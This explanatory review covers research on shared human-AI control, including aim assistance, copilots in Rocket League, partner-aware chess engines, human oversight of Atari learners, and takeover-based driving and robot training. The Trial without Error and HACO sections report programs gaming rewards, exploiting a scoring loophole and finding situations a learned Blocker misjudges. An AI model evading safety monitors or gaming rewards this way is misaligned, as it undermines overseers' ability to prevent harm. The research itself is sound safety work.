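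If an enemy 30 pixels wide stands 300 pixels away and the player's aim is off by 5 degrees, the shot passes 26 pixels from the enemy's centre and misses. Averaging the player's direction with the exact direction to the centre would halve the error, so the shot would pass 13 pixels from the centre and hit. *Gekku Aim* instead replaces the player's direction with the exact one, which removes the error.

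Suppose two enemies are 12 degrees apart. The player wants to hit the left one but aims 7 degrees too far to the right. The aim is then only 5 degrees from the right-hand enemy, so the program shoots that one. HERB's simplest prediction method made the same mistake when it chose the object nearest to the person's hand. A study that only counted hits would record hitting the wrong enemy as a success.

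A study of aim assistance therefore needs to measure both performance and whether players notice the help, because noticing it may affect how much in control they feel. Small corrections toward an enemy the player is already tracking resemble the hidden help that could raise the sense of control in Ueda and colleagues' cursor experiments. A shot that hits the wrong enemy is more like the open assistance that lowered the sense of control in Collier and colleagues' robot arm study.

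Cimolino and Graham describe a device that stimulates a person's forearm muscles to close the hand around a falling ruler. It could react before the person noticed the ruler fall, so its designers delayed it to preserve the person's feeling of having made the catch. *Towards Understanding Shared Bodily Control* (2026) presents a game that uses similar technology, in which the system moves one of the player's arms and the player has to coordinate the other with it to fly symmetrically.

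### A human or a software copilot

Mascetti and colleagues compared human and software copilots in *Rocket League*, a game in which cars push a giant ball into a goal. Thirteen people with upper-limb impairments each played one five-minute match with each kind of copilot, in varying order. Before playing, they chose which of six actions to control themselves: steering, accelerating, braking, boosting, jumping and using the handbrake. Most chose to steer, and two controlled only the steering.

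The software copilot was Nexto, a strong *Rocket League* program that had learned to play the whole game alone. The researchers adapted it to control only the actions the player had given up or agreed to share.

Seven participants said they could not have played without a copilot, and ten said they would use the software at home. Seven preferred the human copilot and five preferred the software. Most of those who preferred the human found the cooperation more natural, partly because they could discuss tactics. Those who preferred the software liked not having to depend on another person, and two found that it played better and more predictably.

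Nexto's skill also caused problems. One participant was reversing toward the ball when the software made the car jump, because a car can turn around faster in the air. The player did not understand the manoeuvre, and the car landed facing the wrong way. Another participant controlled the boost while the software steered. As she boosted toward the ball, the fuel ran low and the software turned away to refuel, but she could not explain why it had turned. Both decisions make sense for a program that controls the whole car and can complete its plan. Players with experience of similar games usually adapted quickly.

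When both partners controlled the same action, the software tended to take it over. One man who shared the jump button pressed it 22 times when he played with the human copilot, who pressed it 13 times. When he played with the software, he pressed it 4 times and the software pressed it 72 times. He felt more supported by the software, although the division of actions was the same. Another participant took credit for a good jump that the software had made.

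The comparison cannot show why people preferred one copilot to the other, because the two differed in several ways. Unlike Nexto, the human copilot, who was one of the researchers, adapted to each participant and could talk, but was a less skilled player. Testing a weaker program with a more human style, or a program that could talk, would help separate these explanations. Participants suggested voice commands and arrows that announce the copilot's next action. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu designed a program that communicates with a person in ordinary language. The two take turns moving a single token and need to communicate because each may lack information the other has.

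### Two ways to share a chess game

Because chess engines can estimate the chance of winning from any position, researchers can measure how much a strong player's style matters to a weak partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong programs with weak ones and had the teams play in two ways.

In the first arrangement, a coin flip before every move decides which partner makes it, and the two cannot consult each other. Hamade and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that may have to hand control to its driver at any moment. The second, called "hand and brain", is a popular way for people to play chess in pairs. The strong partner, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak partner, the hand, then chooses which knight to move and where.

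The conventional strong engine was a small version of Leela, an open-source program based on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The weak partner was Maia, a neural network that imitates human players of a chosen strength. Most experiments used a version that imitates players at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess.

A move that is best for Leela alone may be bad for the team. Suppose move A gives an 80% chance of winning if a strong player continues, but only one follow-up preserves the advantage. The weak partner finds it 30% of the time and otherwise drops the chance to 30%. Move B gives 72%, and the weak partner preserves this 90% of the time and otherwise drops it to 50%. Leaving out the opponent's reply, the coin-flip game gives

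A: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30) = 62.5%

B: 0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 50) = 70.9%

Move B is better for the team, although an engine playing alone should choose A. If the weak partner made fewer than about 24% of the moves, A would be better for the team too.

The same problem arises in hand and brain. Suppose the best move is a knight move worth 80%, but a hand that hears "knight" finds it only 40% of the time and otherwise plays a knight move worth 40%. Naming the knight is then worth 56% on average, so the brain should say "rook" if the hand's likely rook moves are all worth about 65%.

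### Engines built for a weaker partner

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of engine that take the partner into account.

*Tree* adds a search of future positions to Maia. It explores the moves that Maia predicts are likely, so its plans account for how its partner plays. It does not use a strong engine.

*Expector* directly performs the calculation shown in the examples, using models of the other players and Leela's estimates of the chance of winning. In the coin-flip game, it looks ahead to the opponents' reply and its own team's next move. Either the strong or the weak player on each team may make that team's move, which gives four equally likely cases. Expector chooses the move with the highest average chance of winning across these cases. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.

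*Attuned* is a version of Leela trained further on games played by teams of Leela and Maia. It learned from the results of those games and does not need to simulate its partner during play.

Each engine then teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and another copy of Maia. The score is the share of games won, with a draw counting as half a win. In the coin-flip games, the teams played every sequence of flips twice, swapping colours in between, so that a lucky sequence would not favour either side.

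| Engine | Alone against Leela in ordinary chess | Coin-flip teams | Hand-and-brain teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.5% | Above 50% | 60% |
| Expector | 14% | 66.5% | Above 50% |
| Attuned | 12.5% (coin-flip version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) | Above 50% | Above 50% |

All three engines beat Leela in both team games, although Leela easily beat them in ordinary chess. Expector's scores put it about 315 Elo points below Leela when each plays alone, but put its coin-flip team about 120 points above Leela's. The controller that performs best alone may not be the best partner, because its moves can lead to positions that the partner cannot handle.

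When Hamade and colleagues used Maia as the strong partner too, its team lost to Leela's, so weakness alone does not explain the result. Expector gained by playing differently from Leela. It lost 0.21 percentage points more of its team's winning chances per move than Leela did, but its partner lost 0.84 points less per move than Leela's partner.

### Helping the partner or trapping the opponent

An engine can improve its team's result without giving its partner more help. The opposing team also included a copy of Maia, and the engines could win by luring it into mistakes. Expector led the opposing Maia into errors on the next move and left its own partner in positions where that partner played better. Attuned also set traps, but Hamade and colleagues found no immediate benefit to its partner's next move.

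Tree had the best score in hand and brain, even though its choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse than those Maia would have chosen freely. When Tree steered its partner away from the partner's preferred move, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same. Matches against Leela playing alone would measure partnership more clearly, because there would be no weak opponent to trap.

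The engines' results also depended on their partner. Hamade and colleagues tested Expector with 23 versions of Maia that each imitated a particular person, while Expector's calculations used a general model of players at a similar level. Its median score fell to 53.3%, but it still won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the 23. In another test, the weak partner was a version of Stockfish, a conventional engine, limited to Maia's strength but with a very different style. Engines designed for Maia lost with this partner. Knowing how strong a partner is may therefore be less useful than knowing which mistakes it tends to make.

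All of these partners were programs, including the ones that imitated particular people. Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to future work. Maia chooses moves realistically, but it does not get confused by a partner's move or lose confidence, as some of the *Rocket League* players did. It also cannot learn during a game, whereas a person might learn to understand a strong partner's plans and need less protection from difficult positions.

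Some evidence from human players supports the idea. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain with a weaker hand, he often chooses inferior moves that suit his partner better. The *Rocket League* study also supports it for beginners, but the players who liked Nexto best valued its strength. A useful test would have the same people play many games with both a conventional engine and a compatible one, to see whether the compatible engine's advantage shrinks as they get used to their partner.

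## People who take over from or correct a running program

In the coin-flip chess games, chance determines which partner makes the next move. When a person supervises a running program, the program acts by default and the person decides when to step in. These interventions can keep a half-trained program from doing damage, and the program can also learn from them. The main drawback is that someone has to spend time watching.

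### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In reinforcement learning, a program normally has to take a disastrous action before it can learn to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could prevent every disaster while a program learned to play an Atari game. They defined one catastrophe in each of three games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the player's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. Changing the program's action at the last moment can prevent each of these, so the overseer did not need to be good at the game.

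For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of the slowed-down game. Whenever the program chose a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions from a record of which actions the researcher had blocked. The Blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. The researchers tuned it to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it sometimes blocked harmless actions.

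The programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game when they ran without oversight. Oversight eliminated catastrophes in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and the programs still learned to play both games well. In *Road Runner*, it reduced the death rate from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Programs that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, the reason was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a neural network learned earlier. Even after mastering the game, the program tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in 80 games. These attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both its learning and the randomness in its choices. A program therefore needs the Blocker for as long as it keeps learning.

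The trouble in *Road Runner* came from a scoring loophole. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the program from doing this in the usual way. After 16 million frames, however, the program began waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The Blocker did not detect the danger, probably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to what it had been without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

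Unlike a verified backup controller, a learned Blocker comes with no guarantee, and a program that gains reward from a catastrophe may keep searching until it finds a situation the Blocker misjudges. This may not matter if the catastrophe is simple. In *Pong*, the same Blocker stopped every attempt by a program that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

### The cost of watching

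Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time = (seconds per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed as examples)

In *Pong*, the overseer's time came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The 166 was low because the untrained program kept heading for the forbidden zone. It rose to about 100,000 once the program had learned to avoid the zone. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 111 days without a break. Training the Blocker can therefore take longer with a more careful program, because the overseer has to wait longer for each example.

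Harder games would take even longer to supervise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a program might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds a frame, a person would need about two and a half years to watch them all. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their method would not scale to such games, at least with the learning algorithms of the time. They suggest using programs that look for catastrophes early, while someone is watching, or calling the person only when the program nears a dangerous or unfamiliar situation.

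### Learning to drive from takeovers

An overseer who takes the controls gives the program more information than one who only blocks its actions, because the overseer's actions show what the program should have done. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used this to train a simulated car. In their method, human–AI copilot optimization (HACO), the car drives while a person sits at a steering wheel. The person presses a paddle to take over and drives until the danger has passed. The blending weight α drops from 1 to 0 when the person takes over and returns to 1 when the car resumes driving.

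The car receives no reward for reaching its destination or avoiding crashes. It learns a substitute for the action value, called a *proxy value*, from the takeovers. At each moment of a takeover, the program compares the person's action a_h with the action a_n that the car would have taken, and adjusts its estimates to reduce

Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)

This lowers the value of the rejected action and raises the value of the person's action. A second rule passes these values back to earlier states, so the car also learns to prefer actions that lead toward situations it can handle well.

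With this rule alone, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. The proxy values describe the car and the person together, and that combination does well when the person is always in control. HACO therefore adds a cost at the start of each takeover:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between a_n and a_h)

Each action is treated as an arrow that combines steering with acceleration or braking. When a person takes over, the penalty is 0 if their arrow and the car's point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The policy is trained to maximise the proxy value minus the expected future penalty, plus a bonus for trying varied actions. A fixed penalty of 1 per takeover also failed, and the car learned to stay where it was. People react late, so the car may already be correcting its mistake when they take over. A fixed penalty discourages that correction, while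 the angle-based penalty hardly does.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, replaced both parts with fixed targets. Their method, proxy value propagation (PVP), trains the network to give the person's action a value of +1 and the rejected action a value of −1, by minimising

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

For all other driving, the value of an action is the best value available in the next state, multiplied by a factor slightly below 1. If that factor is 0.9, an action that leads directly to a state worth 1 is worth 0.9, and the action before that is worth 0.81.

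PVP assigns values to actions directly, so it can mark a rejected action as bad even though the car never carried it out. If the car instead received a reward of +1 whenever the person drives and −1 for each rejected action, the negative rewards would be lost, because rejected actions never happen and the program cannot observe what would have followed them. The car would then get the positive rewards by driving badly until the person took over.

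### Crashes and human effort

After training, the cars drove without supervision on 50 new simulated road layouts. The table compares these methods with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learned from a hand-written reward that included a penalty for collisions.

| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a person | Safety violations in training | Success rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
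| SAC, no person | 1,000,000 | 0 | about 2,770 | 82% |
| HACO, with steering wheel | 30,000 | 8,316 | 30 | 83% |
| HACO, repeated by Peng and colleagues with keyboard | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 14% |
| PVP, with keyboard | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% |

In the original study, HACO reached the same success rate as SAC after about 50 minutes of supervised driving, with roughly one ninetieth of the violations. Supervision prevented crashes while the car was learning, but the trained car was no safer on its own than one trained with SAC. It averaged 0.79 violations per trip, compared with 0.73 for SAC and 0.16 for a human driver. It also drove slowly and yielded too often, because people usually intervened by braking.

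The two results for HACO are hard to reconcile, especially since three researchers worked on both studies. A keyboard gives coarser commands than a steering wheel, and the second result comes from a single run, so the device, the person or chance could explain the gap. When people intervene also matters. In the original study, the success rate fell from 83% to 40% when people took over less often but for longer. The comparison between HACO and PVP is therefore less certain than it appears in the table, although PVP also did better in another simulator, CARLA, where its success rate was 73% and HACO's was 40%.

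Part of PVP's advantage may come from how predictable its car is. HACO's car chooses actions partly at random, which helps it explore but makes it swerve. Five students with driving licences rated from 1 to 5 how relaxed they felt while training each car. PVP scored 4.7 and HACO 2.3. When Peng and colleagues added randomness to PVP, its success rate in CARLA fell to 20%, and people said they could not react in time when the car suddenly turned toward the roadside.

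Both studies include proofs that limit the danger during training, but the limits depend on the person. In the PVP version, the share of steps with an undesired action is at most

κ + ε·ψ

where κ is the chance per step that the car does something undesired and the person does not intervene, ε is the chance that the person's own action is undesired, and ψ is the share of steps the person drives. With κ = ε = 0.001 and ψ = 0.37, the limit over 40,000 steps is about 55 undesired actions. If fatigue triples κ, the limit rises to about 135. Tripling ε instead raises it only to about 84, because the person drives for only part of the time. In this example, staying alert matters more than driving well.

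Later methods relax some of the demands on the person. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which turns the start of each intervention into a negative reward. The program learns that something was wrong without having to assume that the person's correction was nearly ideal. Another, HIL-SERL, stores the corrections both with earlier demonstrations and with the program's own experience. *UniIntervene++* itself uses a second program, which learns alongside the first, to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. Like the Blocker, this second program could reduce the hours of human work, but the person remains as a last safeguard and still has to notice when both programs are wrong.

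### When either side can switch the mode

People who operate rescue robots often have a second task, such as describing to their team what the camera shows. They could let the robot drive itself while they do this, but many don't trust it to. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, operators drove robots entirely by remote control, although the robots had some autonomous abilities.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, studied robots with two modes, remote control and autonomous navigation. In a *human-initiative* system, only the operator can switch between modes, while in a *mixed-initiative* system, which is a form of trading control, a program called the control switcher can also do so. Their switcher uses a running measure of performance, expert knowledge and simple information about the context to decide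 whether a switch would help.

The researchers ran one experiment in simulation and one with a real robot, both modelled on disaster response. Systems that let the operator change modes performed better in navigation tasks than systems with a single fixed mode. In the simulation, mixed initiative led to better navigation, better performance on a demanding second task and lower workload than human initiative.

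The experiment with the real robot revealed *conflict for control*, in which the operator and the switcher override each other's choice of who drives. Suppose an operator slows down to inspect a crack in a wall. The switcher detects poor progress and turns on autonomous navigation, the operator turns it off, and the switcher may soon turn it on again. MCAS produced a dangerous version of this cycle on the 737 MAX. Unlike a driver with haptic guidance, who can push harder, an operator in a switching system may lose all control until the next switch.

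Conflict is likely whenever the switcher's measure of performance leaves out something the operator cares about. Chiou and colleagues say the other main challenge is designing switchers that take account of context. They had earlier found that performance alone does not necessarily determine how people choose between modes, so a switcher that judged performance perfectly could still annoy its operator.

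One way to avoid such conflicts is to specify in advance who decides in each situation. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) describes a mathematical model that separates proposing an action from carrying it out. In an advisory arrangement, the robot might suggest crossing a bridge, and the person can accept or reject the suggestion. In an authorisation arrangement, the robot needs approval before it crosses. The rule can change with the person's attention, so a robot whose supervisor is distracted falls back on some other behaviour. However, the model assumes that the system can observe the person's attention, which is difficult in practice.

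### Asking for help before a fatal mistake

In the methods described so far, the person has to notice the danger. The program can instead ask for help, and researchers have studied mathematically when it can ask rarely and still be safe.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts with a program that must choose between two actions. One earns 1 point and lets the program continue, while the other leads to a *trap*, a state where it earns nothing forever. Without information about which is which, no algorithm can be sure of choosing correctly. Most theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that traps don't exist or that the program can start again. Algorithms designed under the second assumption typically end up in every trap they encounter.

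Kosoy's program can instead delegate a move to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must meet two conditions:

- It never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- In every state, it takes one of the best long-term actions with a probability greater than some number ε.

The advisor can therefore be a mediocre player, but it has to be perfectly safe. If ε is 0.1, for example, it needs to choose a best action only slightly more than a tenth of the time.

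The program starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best plan for that hypothesis over a fixed period. Before each move, it checks the other hypotheses. If the advisor would never take the action under any one of them, the action might be a trap, so the program delegates to the advisor. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the program acts alone, because the advisor only takes safe actions.

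The program delegates less over time because delegating eliminates hypotheses. Suppose it has picked the correct hypothesis but delegates because another hypothesis rules out the action it would take. Each time it delegates, the advisor takes that action with a probability above ε, and taking it proves the other hypothesis wrong. With ε = 0.1, eliminating that hypothesis should take fewer than ten delegations on average. Since the list of hypotheses is finite, the program eventually has no reason to delegate.

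Kosoy's main theorem depends on the planning horizon h, roughly the number of future rounds the program takes into account. For large h, the theorem guarantees that the average loss per round, compared with the best possible policy, is at most proportional to h^(−1/4). The number of delegations is very likely to be at most on the order of h^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on the average loss falls to a tenth and the limit on delegations grows about tenfold.

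The theorem requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the hypotheses must include the correct one. The limit on the loss grows slightly faster than the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 makes the limit more than 1,000 times larger.

### A guarantee without a list of worlds

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), a program sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. The method doesn't use a list of possible worlds. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the program tries to maximise the product of these probabilities across rounds. A small average risk is not good enough, because a 99.9% chance of safety per round gives only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

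The program never observes these probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's actions. It can apply them elsewhere because of an assumption called *local generalisation*. If the mentor would take one action in situation x and another in a similar situation x′, using the action from x′ in x changes the probability of safety by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

With L = 0.1, copying the mentor's action from a situation 0.02 away adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

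Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough to guarantee safety. In the worst case, a program that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof uses a world in which the correct action varies unpredictably between many small regions. Suppose there are 10,000 regions and the program may ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has to guess in at least nine tenths of the regions, and about half of those guesses are wrong. With L = 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the program's chance of having avoided catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

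A good guarantee needs a mentor whose behaviour is simple enough to learn, such as one who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some unknown distance. In this example, the situations must also vary somewhat randomly, because an opponent who chose them exactly could keep testing the program near that distance. Plaut and colleagues state these conditions using the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how hard a class of rules is to learn.

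Their algorithm keeps a weight for each rule the mentor might be following. It occasionally queries the mentor at random and lowers the weights of rules that predict the wrong answer, which limits the number of mistakes. It also queries the mentor whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the candidate action, which limits the harm from each mistake. These queries become less frequent as the mentor's answers cover more of the possible situations. The algorithm also makes fewer random queries when it has more rounds to learn from.

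If T is the number of rounds and n the number of features that describe a situation, the main theorem gives these limits, leaving out constants and logarithms:

extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1))

share of rounds with a question ≤ T^(−1/(4n+2))

Both go to zero as T grows, but slowly when there are many features. A million times more rounds reduces the limit on the share of questions by 90% with one feature, but by only 28% with ten. A real program might need fewer questions than this worst-case limit, but the theorem does not guarantee that a robot described by dozens of features will soon become independent.

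The guarantee compares the program with its mentor, so the program can be unsafe if the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no one can supervise a high-stakes application safely, it may be better not to build it. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule and always answers in time. A driver who gets tired and needs several seconds to take over would violate both assumptions.

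In this model, an action's effects on later situations don't count toward the program's performance. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to worlds where actions can permanently change what happens next. They prove that a program with a mentor can earn nearly as much reward per round as its standard of comparison while asking for help less and less often, without ever starting over. Unlike Kosoy's theorem, theirs allows infinitely many states.

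### Correcting large pretrained robot policies

In recent robotics, the running program is often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A VLA can attempt many tasks without further training, but may fail when someone moves an object or changes the instruction. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets a person correct such a model with a gamepad while it runs. The method changes only the model's final command, so it works without retraining the model or changing how it computes its actions.

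If the person does nothing, the VLA has full control and α is 1. When the person moves the controls, one of three arbitration rules applies:

- *Takeover* sets α to 0, so the robot follows only the person.
- *Equal blending* sets α to 0.5.
- *Agreement weighting* sets α = 1/(1 + exp(−6·cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands.

Under agreement weighting, the VLA has a share of 99.8% if both commands point the same way, 50% if they are at right angles and 0.2% if they are opposite. The person therefore gains control only by disagreeing strongly. In Trautman's pillar example, the two commands are 40 degrees apart, so α is 0.99 and the robot passes the pillar safely but on its own side. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that blending can steer objects into obstacles, and note that a person can make the robot back up by pushing directly against its movement.

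Fourteen able-bodied people tried the three rules and ordinary remote control in simulation, where they put cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. They did not know which rule was active.

| | VLA alone | Person alone | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
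| Simulation: success | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Simulation: time with human input | 0% | 100% | 32.2% | 46.5% | 42.9% |
| Simulation: workload (NASA-TLX) | none | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| Real arm: success | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Real arm: time with human input | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Real arm: workload (NASA-TLX) | none | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

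All three rules beat the VLA alone, both in simulation and on the real arm. On the real arm, all three were also significantly better than the person alone, but in simulation only agreement weighting was. Equal blending brought no improvement there, probably because one task required the person to push against the VLA for a long time, and equal weights then cancel much of the movement.

Takeover had the highest success rate on the real arm and the second highest in simulation, although it does not combine the two commands. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting people take over and hand back control, and less from the blending formula. The published tests compare each rule with unassisted control, so they do not establish which of the three is best. The figures for human input also count only the time when people moved the controls, but people still had to watch the robot the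 rest of the time to notice its mistakes.

The VLA almost always failed alone on these tasks, which left plenty of room for improvement. On CALVIN, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, it completed without help 91.3% of the steps it attempted. An expert using agreement weighting raised this to 94.9% while giving commands 13.7% of the time. The share of five-step sequences completed in full rose from 63% to 77%, but this is a difference of only four sequences out of 30 per condition.

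Sharing control mainly saved experts time and effort. On ten simulated tasks with moved objects or changed instructions, the VLA alone succeeded 15% of the time and an expert alone 98.8%. Under the three rules, the two together succeeded between 92.6% and 97.4% of the time, but the expert needed only 11 to 13 seconds per successful attempt, compared with 46 seconds alone, and gave commands at no more than 30% of the steps.

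Assistron, also from 2026, combines the commands earlier in the process. According to Zhou and colleagues, it automatically identifies which phases of a task need human intervention. It then feeds the person's commands into *flow matching*, in which the model gradually turns random noise into an action, much like the diffusion copilots for Lunar Lander. Guiding the model toward a movement it might have generated anyway could avoid the collisions that averaging can cause. But unlike SAPS, Assistron needs access to the model's internal computations. The SAPS experiments did not include Assistron, so they did not test whether combining the commands earlier works better.

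Zhou and colleagues also tested SAPS with a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who operated large joysticks and buttons with his shoulders. In simulation, the three rules raised his success rate by 8.3% and cut his completion time by 16.9% on average. With the real arm, the rules made him 15.5% faster but no more successful. He still ranked unassisted control first in both settings, and with the real arm he rated it as less work than any of the rules. He was very experienced with robot arms but had no training with SAPS. The researchers did not tell him which rule was active, so he had to work out how the robot would respond each time he stepped in.
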